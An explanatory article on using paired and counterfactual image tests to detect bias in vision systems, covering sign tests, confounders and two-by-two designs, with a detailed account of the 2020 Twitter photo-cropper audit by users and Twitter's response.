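# Swapping and editing images to test vision systems for bias

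## What a paired image test is and what it can show

A paired image test checks whether a computer vision system treats people differently because of how they look. The tester gives the system two images that differ in one respect, such as the order of two faces or the colour of a hand, and compares the outputs. Academics, companies and ordinary users have run such tests on photo croppers, image labellers, gender classifiers and software that scores job interviews. More recently they have tested vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text.

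Paired image tests suit black-box systems, whose inputs and outputs a tester can observe but whose code, weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and training data the tester cannot access. Most commercial vision products are black boxes to everyone outside the company that makes them, and in a looser sense to the company's own engineers too. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (Shukla, 2025) uses the term in this looser sense for deep neural networks in general, because nobody can easily tell how such a network gets from an input to an output.

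Paired tests come in two kinds. An order swap exchanges the positions of two images without changing them. An attribute edit changes one feature of an image, such as skin tone, a beard or glasses, and keeps the rest the same. Researchers call the edited version a counterfactual image because it shows how the picture would look if that feature were different. A test can also compare two edited images. In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) show a model two edited versions of the same photograph and make it choose one.

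### The inference from a single pair

If two inputs are identical except in some feature X, and the system is deterministic, so that the same input always produces the same output, then any difference between the two outputs must be due to X, because nothing else changed. The tester can draw this causal conclusion for that input without knowing anything about how the system works.

A paired image test on one image does not show how often or how strongly the changed feature matters in other images. If the two outputs are the same, the tester can conclude only that the change did not affect the result for that image, not that the system ignores the feature.

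The easier assumption to fix is that a system always gives the same answer to the same picture. Many vision-language models choose their words partly at random, so their answers can vary between runs, and a tester has to compare how often each answer appears. In *StylisticBias*, Kolli, Cavelius and colleagues (2026) asked six models 25 either-or questions about each portrait, such as whether the person was confident or insecure, or wealthy or poor. They asked each question twelve times, using four orderings of the prompt and three random seeds. Varying the order guards against position bias, a system's tendency to favour an option because of where it appears. Each image's score is its share of favourable answers, from 0 to 1, and the effect of an edit is the edited image's score minus the original's. If a model picked "confident" for a plain face in 6 answers out of 12 and for the same face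 with glasses in 9, the effect would be +0.25.

The harder assumption to meet is that the images differ only in X, because image-editing tools make changes nobody asked for. Shukla warns that the tool may carry biases of its own. If it softened a smile whenever it darkened a face, a tester would attribute the effect of the smile to skin tone. Kolli and colleagues generated 500 synthetic faces and about 50 variants of each, checked 90 per cent of the images by hand and found that 98 per cent of those passed. But every clothing edit in their study also changes the framing, because the original portraits show only head and shoulders and clothing needs a full-body picture. Clothing produced the largest shifts in the study, and Kolli and colleagues caution readers to bear the framing in mind.

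### An order swap, worked through

Suppose a photo cropper must reduce a tall image to a small preview with room for only one face. The image has face A at the top and face B at the bottom, with a wide blank space between them. Twitter users gave the site's cropper images like this in September 2020, using portraits of Barack Obama and Mitch McConnell. The tester records which face the cropper keeps, then swaps the two faces and records the choice again, which gives four possible results.

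| A above B | B above A | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps A | Keeps A | Position alone does not decide; something in A's picture wins |
| Keeps B | Keeps B | Position alone does not decide; something in B's picture wins |
| Keeps A | Keeps B | The top place wins both times |
| Keeps B | Keeps A | The bottom place wins both times |

Suppose the system gives faces A and B scores *a* and *b*, and adds *t* to the score of whichever face is on top (*t* is negative if the system favours the bottom). A wins from the top if *a* + *t* > *b*, and from the bottom if *a* > *b* + *t*. Both hold only if *a* − *b* is greater than the size of *t*. So if A wins in both positions, the difference between the pictures was larger than the effect of position, which may still be large. If the same position wins both times, the faces' scores differed by less than the size of *t*. Real systems may not simply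 add the effect of position to a score, but the same point applies.

If A is white, B is Black, and the cropper picks A in both positions, the result does not establish racial bias, because any two photographs of different people also differ in lighting, background, expression, clothing and the size of the head in the frame. A deterministic cropper that selects only for sharp edges, for example, would pick the photograph with the sharper edges every time, in either position. A cropper that responded only to features unrelated to race would still choose the white face in about half of all such pairs.

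Running the same pair through a deterministic system again adds no evidence about whether it favours white faces, because it will give the same result. Suppose one hypothesis is that the system picks the white face in 50 per cent of pairs, and another is that it does so in 60 per cent. If it picks the white face in one pair, that result is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 times as likely on the second hypothesis as on the first, which is very weak evidence. After a thousand repetitions of that pair, the ratio is still 1.2. If the system instead picked the white face in each of twenty different pairs, the ratio would be about 38. Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021), who studied their own company's cropper in *Image Cropping on Twitter*, credit a Twitter user with pointing out at the time that one example is not enough to establish a systematic disparity.

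### Many pairs, and what makes them independent

The simplest way to weigh many pairs is the sign test. The tester takes N pairs, each with one person from each group, and counts the number *k* in which the more successful group wins. The hypothesis under test is that either group is equally likely to win any given pair, as if the system tossed a fair coin. This is demographic parity for the two-person case: the system selects members of the two groups at equal rates, half the time each. The probability of a result at least as lopsided as the one observed, in either direction, is

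p = 2 × [C(N, *k*) + C(N, *k*+1) + … + C(N, N)] / 2^N

where C(N, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* pairs out of N. With 20 pairs and 15 white wins, p is 0.041, just under the customary threshold of 0.05. With 14 white wins it is 0.115, and a fair coin would do as much about one time in nine. Five wins out of five give 0.0625, so no test with fewer than six pairs can reach the threshold at all. Small tilts take a great deal of data. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a system that picks one group 54 per cent of the time, a tester needs about 1,200 pairs.

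If the same position wins both times a pair is shown, the pair counts as a tie, and the sign test leaves it out. The tester should still report the number of ties. If the face on top wins both times in 180 of 200 pairs, position affects the outcome far more than anything about the faces does, regardless of the results for the other 20.

The formula assumes that the pairs are independent, and it is easy to break that assumption without noticing. *Methodological issues when using face prototypes* (Bovet, Tognetti and Pollet, 2022) illustrates the error with a researcher who wants to know whether men are taller than women. The researcher measures one man six times and one woman six times, then runs the statistics on twelve measurements, although there are only two independent cases. Having 200 people measure the same man and woman would make the two heights more precise but would not add any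 cases. Similarly, in an image test, resizing a pair, mirroring it or giving it a new background colour produces more outputs without adding more people to the sample.

Reusing faces across pairs is a subtler way to overcount evidence. Pairing each of ten white faces with each of ten Black faces makes 100 pairs from only 20 people. If one white portrait is unusually bright, it may get the better result in all ten of its pairs, and the sign test will count that one photograph as ten pieces of evidence. Using each face only once avoids this problem. Where that is impractical, the statistical model has to treat the faces as a sample from a larger population and allow for how much individual faces vary.

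Brain-imaging researchers have the same problem with the words and pictures they show to volunteers. Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017) argue in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* that unless the analysis allows for variation between items, a result holds only for the exact items used, such as "chair", "house" and "tree", and not for nouns in general. They cite earlier work in which ignoring this variation pushed the false positive rate above 50 per cent under realistic conditions. Adding volunteers makes the inflation worse, because it increases confidence in a result that still rests on the same few items.

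How the tester finds the pairs also matters. When people try a few photographs and post only the striking result, no formula can later correct for the results they left out.

*Picturing Perceptions* (Khanna, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, a vision-language model from OpenAI, on portraits from the Chicago Face Database, a research set of standardised photographs of volunteers who reported their own race and gender. The researchers showed the model 64 pairs of portraits and asked which person was likely to earn more. They ran the whole series 100 times, collecting 6,400 answers, and kept the majority answer for each pair. Because GPT-5 answers partly at random, a single run might mislead, and the repetition establishes what the model tends to answer about those pairs. But each of the eight groups in the study (men and women of four ethnicities) appears in only 16 pairs, and further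 runs would only have added more answers about the same pairs.

### Hidden scores and near ties

A tester sees the crop or label that a vision system produces, but not the numbers that usually lie behind it. Twitter's cropper gave each point on a grid a saliency score, which predicted how strongly that part of the image would draw human gaze, and then cropped around the highest-scoring point. Yee and colleagues, who worked at Twitter and could inspect the scores, report that in pictures of several people the scores on different individuals usually differ only slightly. The cropper still kept only one point, and even an exact tie would have gone the same way every time if the tie-breaking rule was deterministic. A tester who sees only the crop therefore cannot tell whether the winning score was slightly or much higher than the others.

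A flipped result is good evidence that the edited feature mattered for that image, but weak evidence that it mattered much. Suppose a system chooses the face with the higher score, and face A scores 0.412 while face B scores 0.409. An edit that adds only 0.004 to B's score reverses the choice, which looks like a dramatic change to the tester. If the scores are instead 0.60 and 0.30, an edit that adds 0.25 to the lower score has an effect about sixty times as large, but the choice stays the same and the tester sees no change.

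A flip may occur only because the two images were nearly tied, so testers can run control edits that should not matter, such as trimming a few pixels from the border. If those flip the choice in 10 per cent of pairs, a 12 per cent flip rate after a change of skin tone is weak evidence of bias. The direction of the flips is more informative than their frequency. If lightening a face turns 18 losses into wins and 3 wins into losses, near ties alone are unlikely to explain the imbalance (sign test on the 21 flips, p = 0.0015). A tester can also make the edit in small steps and use the step at which the choice reverses as a rough measure of the hidden margin between the two images.

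When a system answers partly at random, repeating the test gives some information about how strongly it favours one answer, because a model that picks A in 52 runs out of 100 is closer to a tie than one that picks A in 98. Taking the majority answer discards this information. Khanna and colleagues found GPT-5 substantially more biased than the 283 American adults who judged the same pairs, with all groups of women underestimated. Some of that gap may come from the scoring, because the human figures are averages over individuals who disagreed with one another, whereas the majority rule counts a 52 per cent leaning the same as a unanimous choice.

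### Confounders and the two-by-two design

A lopsided sign test on many independent pairs shows that the system selects one group's photographs more often, but not what in the photographs is responsible. A confounder is a feature that varies along with the one under test and could itself explain the difference in output. Suppose the light-skinned people in a collection of portraits smile more often than the dark-skinned people. A system that responds only to smiles will then favour light-skinned people across many pairs.

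Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, examined a well-known test set of parliamentarians' portraits and found that almost none of the light-skinned women in it had short hair. Hair length may affect whether a classifier labels a face male or female, so a higher error rate for dark-skinned women on that test set could come from skin, hair or both. Balakrishnan and colleagues call tests on such collections observational. In experimental tests, the researcher manipulates the feature directly. Observational results describe what the system does with photographs like those in the collection, which is often what the people in the photographs care about, but they are a poor guide to why error rates differ.

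One way to reduce confounding is to match the pairs on other features. Khanna and colleagues chose faces that differed by less than one standard deviation on attractiveness, trustworthiness, dominance, perceived age and median luminance (brightness). Matching can only deal with features that somebody has measured. Matching on brightness is also difficult because skin tone, the lightness and colour of skin in an image, affects how bright a portrait is. Pairs matched closely on brightness will therefore tend to leave out the people whose skin differs most. The same problem arises with contrast against the background, which Yee and colleagues consider as a possible reason for their image cropper's behaviour. Whether contrast counts as a confounder depends on the question. Testers should let it vary if they want to know whether the system responds to skin tone by any route, but they must hold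 it constant to find out whether the system responds to skin tone apart from contrast. Even then, the test may not show how the system responds to race, since scholars dispute whether changing skin tone amounts to changing race at all.

When a suspected confounder can also be edited, it is better to vary both features in every combination. In a two-by-two design on skin tone and smiling, the tester makes four versions of every portrait: light and neutral, light and smiling, dark and neutral, dark and smiling. The tester pairs each version with the same comparison picture and counts how often the system selects the portrait. Here are invented results for three systems, in per cent.

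| System | Light, neutral | Light, smiling | Dark, neutral | Dark, smiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to smiles only | 50 | 70 | 50 | 70 |
| Responds to smiles and, separately, to skin tone | 50 | 70 | 40 | 60 |
| Rewards smiles less on dark skin | 50 | 70 | 50 | 54 |

The main effect of skin tone is the light-minus-dark difference, averaged over neutral and smiling faces. It is 0 points in the top row, 10 in the middle row and 8 in the bottom row. The interaction is the gain from smiling on light skin minus the gain from smiling on dark skin. It is 0 points in the top and middle rows and 16 in the bottom row. The main effect alone would be misleading in the bottom row, because the light-minus-dark difference is 0 points for neutral faces and 16 for smiling ones.

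The smiles-only system also shows how an uncontrolled comparison can mislead. If 80 per cent of the light-skinned people in a set of ordinary photographs smile and 30 per cent of the dark-skinned people do, the system will select the light-skinned people 66 per cent of the time and the dark-skinned people 56 per cent of the time. The ten-point gap comes from the difference in smiling, because the system does not respond to skin tone.

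Interactions occur in practice, and averages can hide them. In the tests by Kolli and colleagues, multiple piercings shifted the models' judgements in an unfavourable direction for men (−0.023 on a scale from −1 to +1) and in a favourable direction for women (+0.011). Long hair did the same (−0.021 and +0.006). The shifts are small, but an audit that averaged over men and women would have found almost no effect from piercings. Designs can also use more than two levels of an attribute. Balakrishnan and colleagues generated five-by-five grids of synthetic faces that varied in hair length along one side and skin tone along the other. They had people rate each image so that the analysis could account for unintended changes introduced by the generator.

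Near ties make these tables harder to interpret. A smile might add the same amount to every hidden score and still raise selection rates unequally, if the light-skinned portraits score close to the comparison picture and the dark-skinned ones score well below it. This interaction is real in that people experience it, but it doesn't show that the system scores a smile differently for different people.

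### Matched job applications

Social scientists applied this reasoning to employers long before anyone applied it to image systems. In a matched-application study, researchers answer real job advertisements with invented applications and vary only the applicant's name. The economists Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, sent nearly 5,000 résumés to more than 1,300 advertisements in Boston and Chicago, randomly assigning distinctively white or distinctively African-American names. Résumés with white names received callbacks 9.65 per cent of the time, and those with African-American names 6.45 per cent. Employers favoured the white applicants in 111 advertisements and the Black applicants in 46. They treated the two groups equally in the other 1,166, mostly by calling nobody. By a sign test on the 157 unequal cases, the probability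 of a split this uneven would be below one in a million if employers were equally likely to favour either group. The study also varied résumé quality, in a two-by-two design with name. A better résumé raised callbacks from 8.50 to 10.79 per cent under a white name and from 6.19 to 6.70 per cent under an African-American one. This 1.78-point interaction is less certain than the main effect, because the cell sizes imply a standard error of about 1.6 points, so chance could account for it.

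In an image test, as in these studies, researchers change a cue and hope that it signals only race, which is a weakness of both methods because the cue may signal other things. A name can also suggest social class, so Bertrand and Mullainathan compared callback rates with the education of mothers who had given their babies each name, and found little sign that class explained the gap. An image test is stronger in one respect, because the tester can give a system both versions of one picture and observe the effect on that picture. Bertrand and Mullainathan sent no employer the same résumé under two names, since that would have revealed the experiment, so their study yields only averages across employers.

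An image test lacks the clean swap of a résumé test. Replacing a name on a résumé leaves every other word as it was, but changing skin tone in a photograph affects the whole face and alters its contrast with the eyes, the hair and the wall behind. Image tests also often lack a defined population. Bertrand and Mullainathan answered Sunday job advertisements in two newspapers for a few set occupations, so their averages describe an identifiable group of employers, while an image tester works with whatever photographs are available. A callback is a step towards a job, whereas a model's forced answer to whether a face looks wealthy or poor has no such settled connection to anything that happens to the person in the picture.

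## Obama and McConnell: Twitter users test the photo cropper

The order swap with portraits of Barack Obama and Mitch McConnell grew out of a complaint about another company's software. On 18 September 2020 Colin Madland, a PhD student, wrote on Twitter about a Black colleague whose head vanished during Zoom video calls whenever he turned on a virtual background. Madland had suggested a plain background and good lighting, but neither helped. During a call with the colleague, he realised that Zoom's software was failing to detect the man's face and had instead picked out "a nice pale globe in the background", as Goforth quotes him in *Twitter’s photo algorithm has been cropping out Black people*.

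Madland's posts included a screenshot of himself and his colleague side by side. On his phone, Twitter's preview showed only the right-hand side of the picture, where Madland appeared. He then flipped the picture so that the men changed places and posted it again. The preview still showed him, according to *Who gets previewed* (2020), an article on the University of Amsterdam blog Masters of Media.

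The flip swapped the order of the two men, which ruled out the simplest explanation, that the cropper favoured the right-hand side of wide pictures. But everything else in each man's half of the screenshot moved with him. The two halves of a video call come from different cameras in different rooms, so they can differ in lighting, sharpness and background as well as in the face.

### How the cropper chose

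Twitter cropped photographs automatically because people upload them in different shapes and the company wanted uniform previews. Its earlier cropper searched for the most prominent face and used the centre of the picture if it found none. According to *Smart Auto Cropping of Images*, a Twitter post from January 2018, the company abandoned this method because many pictures contain no face, and the detector often missed faces and sometimes found faces that were not there.

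The new cropper relied on saliency, a measure of how likely people are to look at each part of a picture. Eye-tracking studies show that people tend to look at faces, text, animals and areas of high contrast, and a neural network trained on eye-tracking records can predict where they would look in a new picture. The best networks were too slow for a site that received millions of images a day, so Twitter's engineers trained a smaller one to imitate them, then removed the parts that required a lot of computation but added little accuracy. The resulting network ran ten times faster. Its predictions were less detailed, which the engineers accepted because they needed to know only roughly where the salient regions were. Such predictions are good enough to find a dog on a lawn, but may be too imprecise to choose between two faces with nearly equal scores.

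Yee and colleagues describe the procedure, which ran once for each preview shape:

1. The network scores every point on a grid laid over the picture, and the software finds the highest score.
2. The software compares the left half of the score map with the right half. To do this it shrinks the map to ten by ten cells, takes the differences between the two sides, and checks whether the 95th percentile of those differences falls below a threshold. If it does, the map counts as nearly symmetric and the software crops to the centre of the picture, wherever the highest point lies.
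3. Otherwise it trims either the height or the width, but not both, until the picture has the right shape. It centres the crop on the highest point as far as the edges of the picture allow.

Some other croppers use the whole map, choosing the window with the most salient points or the largest total score. In Twitter's cropper, a single point determined the crop unless the symmetry rule applied. That rule could confuse a tester, because two similar portraits side by side might produce a nearly symmetric map, and the preview would then show the gap between them.

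None of these steps identifies a face or estimates anyone's race. Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021) recount in *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, a study of how ordinary users investigate algorithms, that a Twitter engineer joined the users' discussion and told them the cropper did not use facial recognition. The cropper could still have treated people of different races differently. If the people in the eye-tracking studies looked longer at lighter faces, for example, the network could have learned to score those faces higher.

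### Arcieri's strip

The day after Madland's post, a programmer, Tony Arcieri (@bascule), announced that he was "trying a horrible experiment". He asked whether the algorithm would pick the face of McConnell, then the Republican leader of the US Senate, or of Obama, the former president. Prabhu, Whaley and Birhane later measured his picture in *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms*. It is a strip 583 pixels wide and 3,000 high, with one portrait at each end. Obama's portrait is 838 pixels high and McConnell's is 936, which leaves 1,226 pixels of white space between them.

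The strip's shape forced the cropper to choose between the two men. Twitter's preview had a 16:9 aspect ratio, so a crop across the full width of the strip was only about 328 pixels high. The white space between the men was almost four times that height, so no preview could include parts of both.

Arcieri posted two versions, one with each man on top, and the preview showed McConnell both times. Other users reversed the order of the attached pictures and the order of the two names in the post's text. Neither change made the preview show Obama, according to PetaPixel's *Twitter’s Photo Cropping Algorithm Draws Heat for Possible Racial Bias* (2020).

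The cropper chose the same man in both arrangements, so something in the portraits mattered more than their position. The men differed in skin tone, but also in tie colour and smile, and McConnell's portrait was about 12 per cent taller.

Prabhu and colleagues also tried the picture on systems from Google and Apple. Twitter's cropper had settled on McConnell's face, but Google's, set to the same preview shape, would have picked Obama. Apple's saliency model, which also learned from records of where people look, gave its highest score to McConnell's red tie. A single pair of photographs can't prove that Twitter's cropper favoured white faces or that Google's favoured Black ones. Recording only which man's portrait was chosen can also mislead, because a test of a cropper built on Apple's model would have counted a win for the white face when the highest score was on his tie.

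### The follow-up edits

Within hours, users proposed other explanations and altered the pictures to test them. Dantley Davis, Twitter's chief design officer, also edited the pictures. The table lists the main changes and their results.

| Change | Who appeared in the preview | What the result rules out | What else the change altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obama and McConnell exchange ties | McConnell | That the red tie alone decided the choice | How strongly each tie stands out from the man wearing it |
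| Inverted colours | Obama | That the choice depended only on shape, size or position | Backgrounds, clothes, eyes, teeth and the white space |
| Extra Obamas, no white space | McConnell | That McConnell won only because of the white space | Two things at once: the number of faces and the gap |
| A photograph of Obama with a higher-contrast smile | Obama | That McConnell's portrait beats any picture of Obama | The entire photograph |
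| Madland without his beard | His Black colleague | That the beard made no difference | Contrast and outline in the lower half of the face |
| Two men in matching suits, hands covered | Davis's text does not say | Nothing, without an outcome | Two things at once: clothes and hands |

The tie swap was the best controlled of these tests. If a red tie adds *r* to its wearer's score, and McConnell's portrait would lead Obama's by *d* with matching ties, then McConnell leads by *d* + *r* with the original ties and *d* − *r* after the swap. He won both times, so *d* must be larger than *r*. The tie may have helped him, but the other differences between the portraits mattered more. Apple's result shows that the theory was sensible to test on a saliency model, even though it failed for Twitter's.

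Inverting the colours had a more dramatic effect and is harder to interpret. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, inversion replaces each colour value *v* with 255 − *v*, so dark areas become light and vice versa. The shapes, the heights of the two portraits and the positions of their features stay the same. If the cropper had chosen McConnell only because his portrait was taller, it should have chosen him again.

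The result fits a preference for the lighter face, but inversion also lightened everything else that was dark in Obama's portrait and turned the white space black. Contrast could also explain the result, depending on how it is measured. Inversion changes two neighbouring areas with values of 200 and 150 to 55 and 105. The difference between them stays at 50, but the ratio of the lighter to the darker rises from 1.33 to 1.91. A cropper that responded only to differences would have made the same choice again, while one that responded to ratios might not. A colour negative also looks unlike almost anything people post, so a network's response to it may reveal little about how it treats ordinary photographs.

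The test with extra Obamas adds very little to Arcieri's original pair as evidence about race, although McConnell's win over a whole crowd of them looked damning. A cropper that follows the single highest-scoring point does not count faces, so if McConnell beats one Obama, he also beats ten with the same score. Extra copies would help Obama only if his score varied with his place in the picture, because more copies would then mean more chances of a high score. McConnell's win therefore suggests that this variation was smaller than his lead. It also shows that his advantage survived a change of surroundings, which matters because the network scores the picture as a whole.

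Kim Sherrell, another user, tried a photograph of Obama with what she called a higher-contrast smile, and this time the cropper chose Obama in every order. This is the clearest evidence from that weekend against the idea that the cropper would always choose the white man, but it does not show that the smile was responsible. Sherrell replaced the photograph instead of editing it, and two photographs of the same person can differ in exposure, background, pose and head size. She also described two features, a smile and higher contrast, that a tester would want to vary separately.

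### Madland's beard

In his best-known edit, Davis took Madland's screenshot and removed Madland's beard. He suspected that the facial hair was affecting the model "because of the contrast with his skin". According to Davis's post, which appears in Refinery29's *Twitter Users Call Out Racial Bias In The Platform’s Photo Preview Generator*, the preview then showed the Black colleague.

The edit shows that the beard mattered in that picture, but it does not rule out an effect of skin tone. In an invented example, Madland's picture scores 0.50 before anything is added for his skin or beard. His lighter skin adds 0.06 and his beard adds 0.05, so he scores 0.61 and beats a colleague who scores 0.58. Without the beard, he would score 0.56 and lose. With the beard but without the advantage of lighter skin, he would score 0.55 and also lose. Either edit alone would reverse the result, so a tester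 who tried only one might name that feature as the cause.

Davis's own explanation also involves skin, because a dark beard stands out more against pale skin than against dark skin. If the cropper was responding to that contrast, the same beard would have helped a light-skinned man more than a dark-skinned one. In a two-by-two design, that would be an interaction between beard and skin tone. Davis could have tested for it by giving the colleague the same beard, or by darkening Madland's skin and leaving the beard unchanged.

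Davis described his other edit, which matched the suits and covered the hands, as an isolated example and "not a scientific test". Controlling for clothes and visible hands made sense, since either could attract a high score. But he changed both at once, so even if the result had reversed, he could not have told which was responsible.

In a set of pictures from a user called @NotAFile, the cropper chose a white man over a Black man in three of four attempts. Davis offered a different explanation for one of them, writing that the cropper was responding to a brighter background. Know Your Meme's *Twitter Image Thumbnail Racial Bias Controversy* presents this as confirmation of another user's claim that the algorithm always targets brightness and dense colour, although Davis was discussing a single example. Swapping the two backgrounds, as Arcieri swapped the ties, would have tested his explanation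 directly.

### The same person in lighter and darker skin

Comparing two images of the same person removes many of the differences between two strangers. Yiqin Fu posted pairs that showed the same person with lighter and darker skin. In another test, reported by Masters of Media, the preview showed whichever of two Michael Jackson photographs had the lighter skin. An automated account then distorted the Jackson pictures until they hardly looked human, and the preview still showed the area where the lighter face had been.

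The distorted version suggests that the cropper did not need a recognisable face and that a patch of light colour might have been enough. However, Masters of Media does not mention swapping the image order for either version, so position could also explain both results. Two photographs of Jackson, like two of Obama, can also differ in much more than skin colour. A tester can avoid most of these differences by making both versions from one photograph, which keeps the pose and expression the same, although the contrast still changes.

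Some users tested the cropper on animals instead of people. When they paired golden retrievers with black Labradors, it kept the lighter dog in the preview, according to We Rep STEM's *What's going on with Twitter's image cropping algorithm* (2020). If that pattern held across many pictures of dogs, it would suggest that brightness or contrast was the cause, since racial associations don't apply to dogs. A general bias toward light subjects would still result in unequal treatment, because it would crop dark-skinned people out of previews more often.

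### The empty half of the skin-and-smile design

A two-by-two design that varied skin tone and smiling, with McConnell's portrait as the comparison picture, would have four combinations. Reports of the September tests cover two of them.

| Obama's picture against McConnell's | Original smile | Higher-contrast smile |
|---|---|---|
| Skin as photographed | McConnell shown | Obama shown |
| Skin lightened | Empty | Empty |

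The two results in the top row came from different photographs, so more than the smile changes from left to right. The bottom row is empty, so nobody can work out the main effect of skin tone or its interaction with smiling. The inverted picture cannot fill the missing cells, because inversion darkened McConnell as well as lightening Obama.

The bottom-left cell, a lightened Obama with his original smile, would have been the most useful. If this version had beaten McConnell, lightening Obama's skin, with the accompanying changes in contrast, would have been enough to reverse the famous result. If McConnell had won again, the effect of lightening would have been smaller than his lead, but it could still have been large enough to decide closer contests.

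At least one user recognised that a smile or glasses might be affecting the cropper's choice. *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (Li, Kingsley and colleagues, 2023) quotes this user's tweet, which recommends darkening McConnell's face and lightening Obama's, then pairing each altered photo with its original. Both photos in a pair would have the same smile and glasses, so those features could not explain the result. This was a better design than any of the edits in the earlier table.

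We Rep STEM reports that in tests with other people, the cropper sometimes preferred a smiling Black man to an unsmiling white man. In those pictures, the smile or something that came with it outweighed any effect of lighter skin. If the two men swapped expressions and the cropper then chose the white man, the smile would explain both results. In other tests that mixed smiling and unsmiling faces, the cropper chose the lightest or the most masculine face. One face can be both, so these tests do not separate the effect of skin tone from that of sex. Vinay Prabhu held expression constant by using 92 pairs of white and Black men with neutral faces.

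### Pairs that went the other way

The cropper had chosen McConnell twice, which gave reason to suspect racial bias, but other pairs soon produced the opposite result. *Is Twitter's image-cropping feature racist?* (Höppner, 2020) describes two pairs that the German broadcaster DW tried: the footballers Jerome Boateng, who is Black, and Bastian Schweinsteiger, who is white, and the actors Will Smith and Tom Cruise. The cropper hid the white man both times. Höppner adds that other users' experiments had mixed results and mentions McConnell's wide smile as a possible reason the cropper chose him.

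By a rough calculation, these examples establish little. In the four pairs (Madland and his colleague, McConnell and Obama, and DW's two), the cropper picked the white face twice and the Black face twice. If we again compare a cropper that picks the white face in 60 per cent of pairs with one that does so in 50 per cent, each white pick multiplies the odds of the 60 per cent cropper by 1.2 and each Black pick multiplies them by 0.8. The four results together multiply the odds by 1.2 × 1.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.92, which barely changes them.

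The four pairs were also not a fair sample, because people shared the results that shocked them. By the time PetaPixel wrote about Arcieri's post, users had retweeted it more than 76,000 times. Users had less reason to post a test if the crop showed the Black man, or showed a different man when the order changed, and such a post was less likely to reach many people.

Scattered examples can also suggest a false pattern. We Rep STEM concluded from users' posts that the cropper preferred men to women when everyone in the picture was of the same race, whereas Twitter's later statistics showed a preference for women. Users had tested a handful of pictures, each with its own lighting and background. When Prabhu and colleagues ran large sets of paired faces through the three companies' systems, they could transform the results by changing the lighting, the background colour or the ratio of height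 to width. They warn that this made it "worryingly easy" to produce figures in support of almost any story, a warning that applies to companies denying bias as well as to critics alleging it.

### How user-led audits spread

Shen and colleagues call this everyday algorithm auditing. Users notice troubling behaviour while using a system for its ordinary purpose, then investigate it, often together. Shen and colleagues divide the process into four phases: someone starts the audit, people raise awareness of the problem, they form and test hypotheses, and ideally the company or someone else fixes the problem. The phases can overlap, and many audits end early.

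Madland had been trying to describe a fault in Zoom, and Shen and colleagues suggest that this prepared him to notice a similar one in Twitter. Each new theory about the fault then led to a new picture. The theory that ties mattered led to the tie swap, and the theory that smiles mattered led to Sherrell's photograph. Researchers call such amateur explanations folk theories. Even a wrong folk theory can be useful, because people can use it to decide what to change next.

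The exchange also worked because Twitter was both the system under test and the place where people discussed it. Anyone could copy Arcieri's format, substitute two other faces and post the result as a reply. Shen and colleagues compare this to how a meme spreads by imitation and variation. By contrast, reviewers on the hotel site Booking.com could communicate only through their hotel reviews. Each of them had to work out more or less alone that the site's formula would not produce a score below 2.5 out of 10, even for a guest who gave every aspect of a stay the lowest mark.

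The strength of the evidence does not seem to determine how far an audit spreads. The Booking.com users proved their point but attracted little publicity. Business owners accused the review site Yelp of hiding good reviews from companies that refused to buy advertising. They never proved it, yet the dispute led to almost 700 lawsuits, all unsuccessful. In January 2019 a user pointed out that Twitter's cropper had cut off the heads of two women in a news picture and kept the heads of two men, but few people joined in and hardly anyone ran further tests. Shen and colleagues consider several reasons why the 2020 case spread much further, including the prominence of the Black Lives Matter movement that year, but leave the question open.

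Li and colleagues collected 11,323 tweets about the 2020 case, posted by 10,160 people between 18 September and 26 November. Activity peaked at 3,378 tweets on the third day after Madland's post, and only about 6 per cent of participants tweeted more than once. The researchers labelled 1,800 tweets from this case and three others by hand, and trained a classifier to sort the rest by the part each played in the audit.

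| Part played in the audit | Share of tweets about the cropper (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Reacting emotionally | 69.2 |
| Providing evidence for or against a hypothesis | 9.7 |
| Placing the case in a wider social or technical context | 8.1 |
| Proposing an explanation or a test | 5.7 |
| Passing on news and information | 4.7 |

By this count, about 15 per cent of the tweets, or roughly 1,700, either tested something or suggested what to test. The classifier was right 88 per cent of the time, so the smaller shares are approximate. Most of the tweets were emotional, and Li and colleagues argue that short, angry posts were useful too, because they raised the profile of the case and helped to bring about a response. Seven of the ten most prolific accounts belonged to people with a background in research or technology, as did five of the ten accounts whose posts attracted the most likes and retweets.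 Eight of those latter ten had more than 1,000 followers.

Shen and colleagues believe that everyday audits may be most powerful when users with varied experience work together. Their evidence is four case studies, which they chose partly because plenty of material was available. These cases can show how a collective audit unfolds but not how often one succeeds, because audits that attracted no attention were unlikely to be included.

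They also distinguish complaints that a single output can justify from those that require a comparison across many cases. When Google Photos labelled Black people as gorillas, one instance was enough, because it should never have happened at all. The complaint about the cropper is of the second kind. The software had to leave somebody out, so a preview that shows one of two men is not an error in itself, and the complaint depends on whom it leaves out over many pictures. By that standard, Shen and colleagues go too far when they describe the users as having uncovered racial discrimination, because the September examples could not establish a pattern.

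In all four of their cases, Shen and colleagues found that users lacked a good way to combine what others had learned. They propose that some participants act as synthesisers, who keep track of the hypotheses and summarise the results. A shared list of the edits to the Obama and McConnell pictures would have shown that nobody had changed skin tone on its own. They also suggest tools to help users run statistical comparisons, and advice from a system's developers about which theories are plausible. They further propose letting users vote for the reports that seem most severe, which would suit the Google Photos case better than the cropper. Voting would push the most shocking pairs to the top, but estimating how often the cropper favours one group requires the unremarkable pairs as well.

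Twitter responded before anyone had settled the statistical question. Its spokeswoman Liz Kelley said on 20 September that the company had tested the model for racial and gender bias before launch and found none, but that it had "more analysis to do". In *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come*, published on 1 October 2020, the company admitted that it should have released those tests at the time. It promised to rely less on automatic cropping and give users more control over their previews. In May 2021 it removed the cropping algorithm and began showing pictures of standard shapes in full.

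## Twitter's own analysis of the cropper

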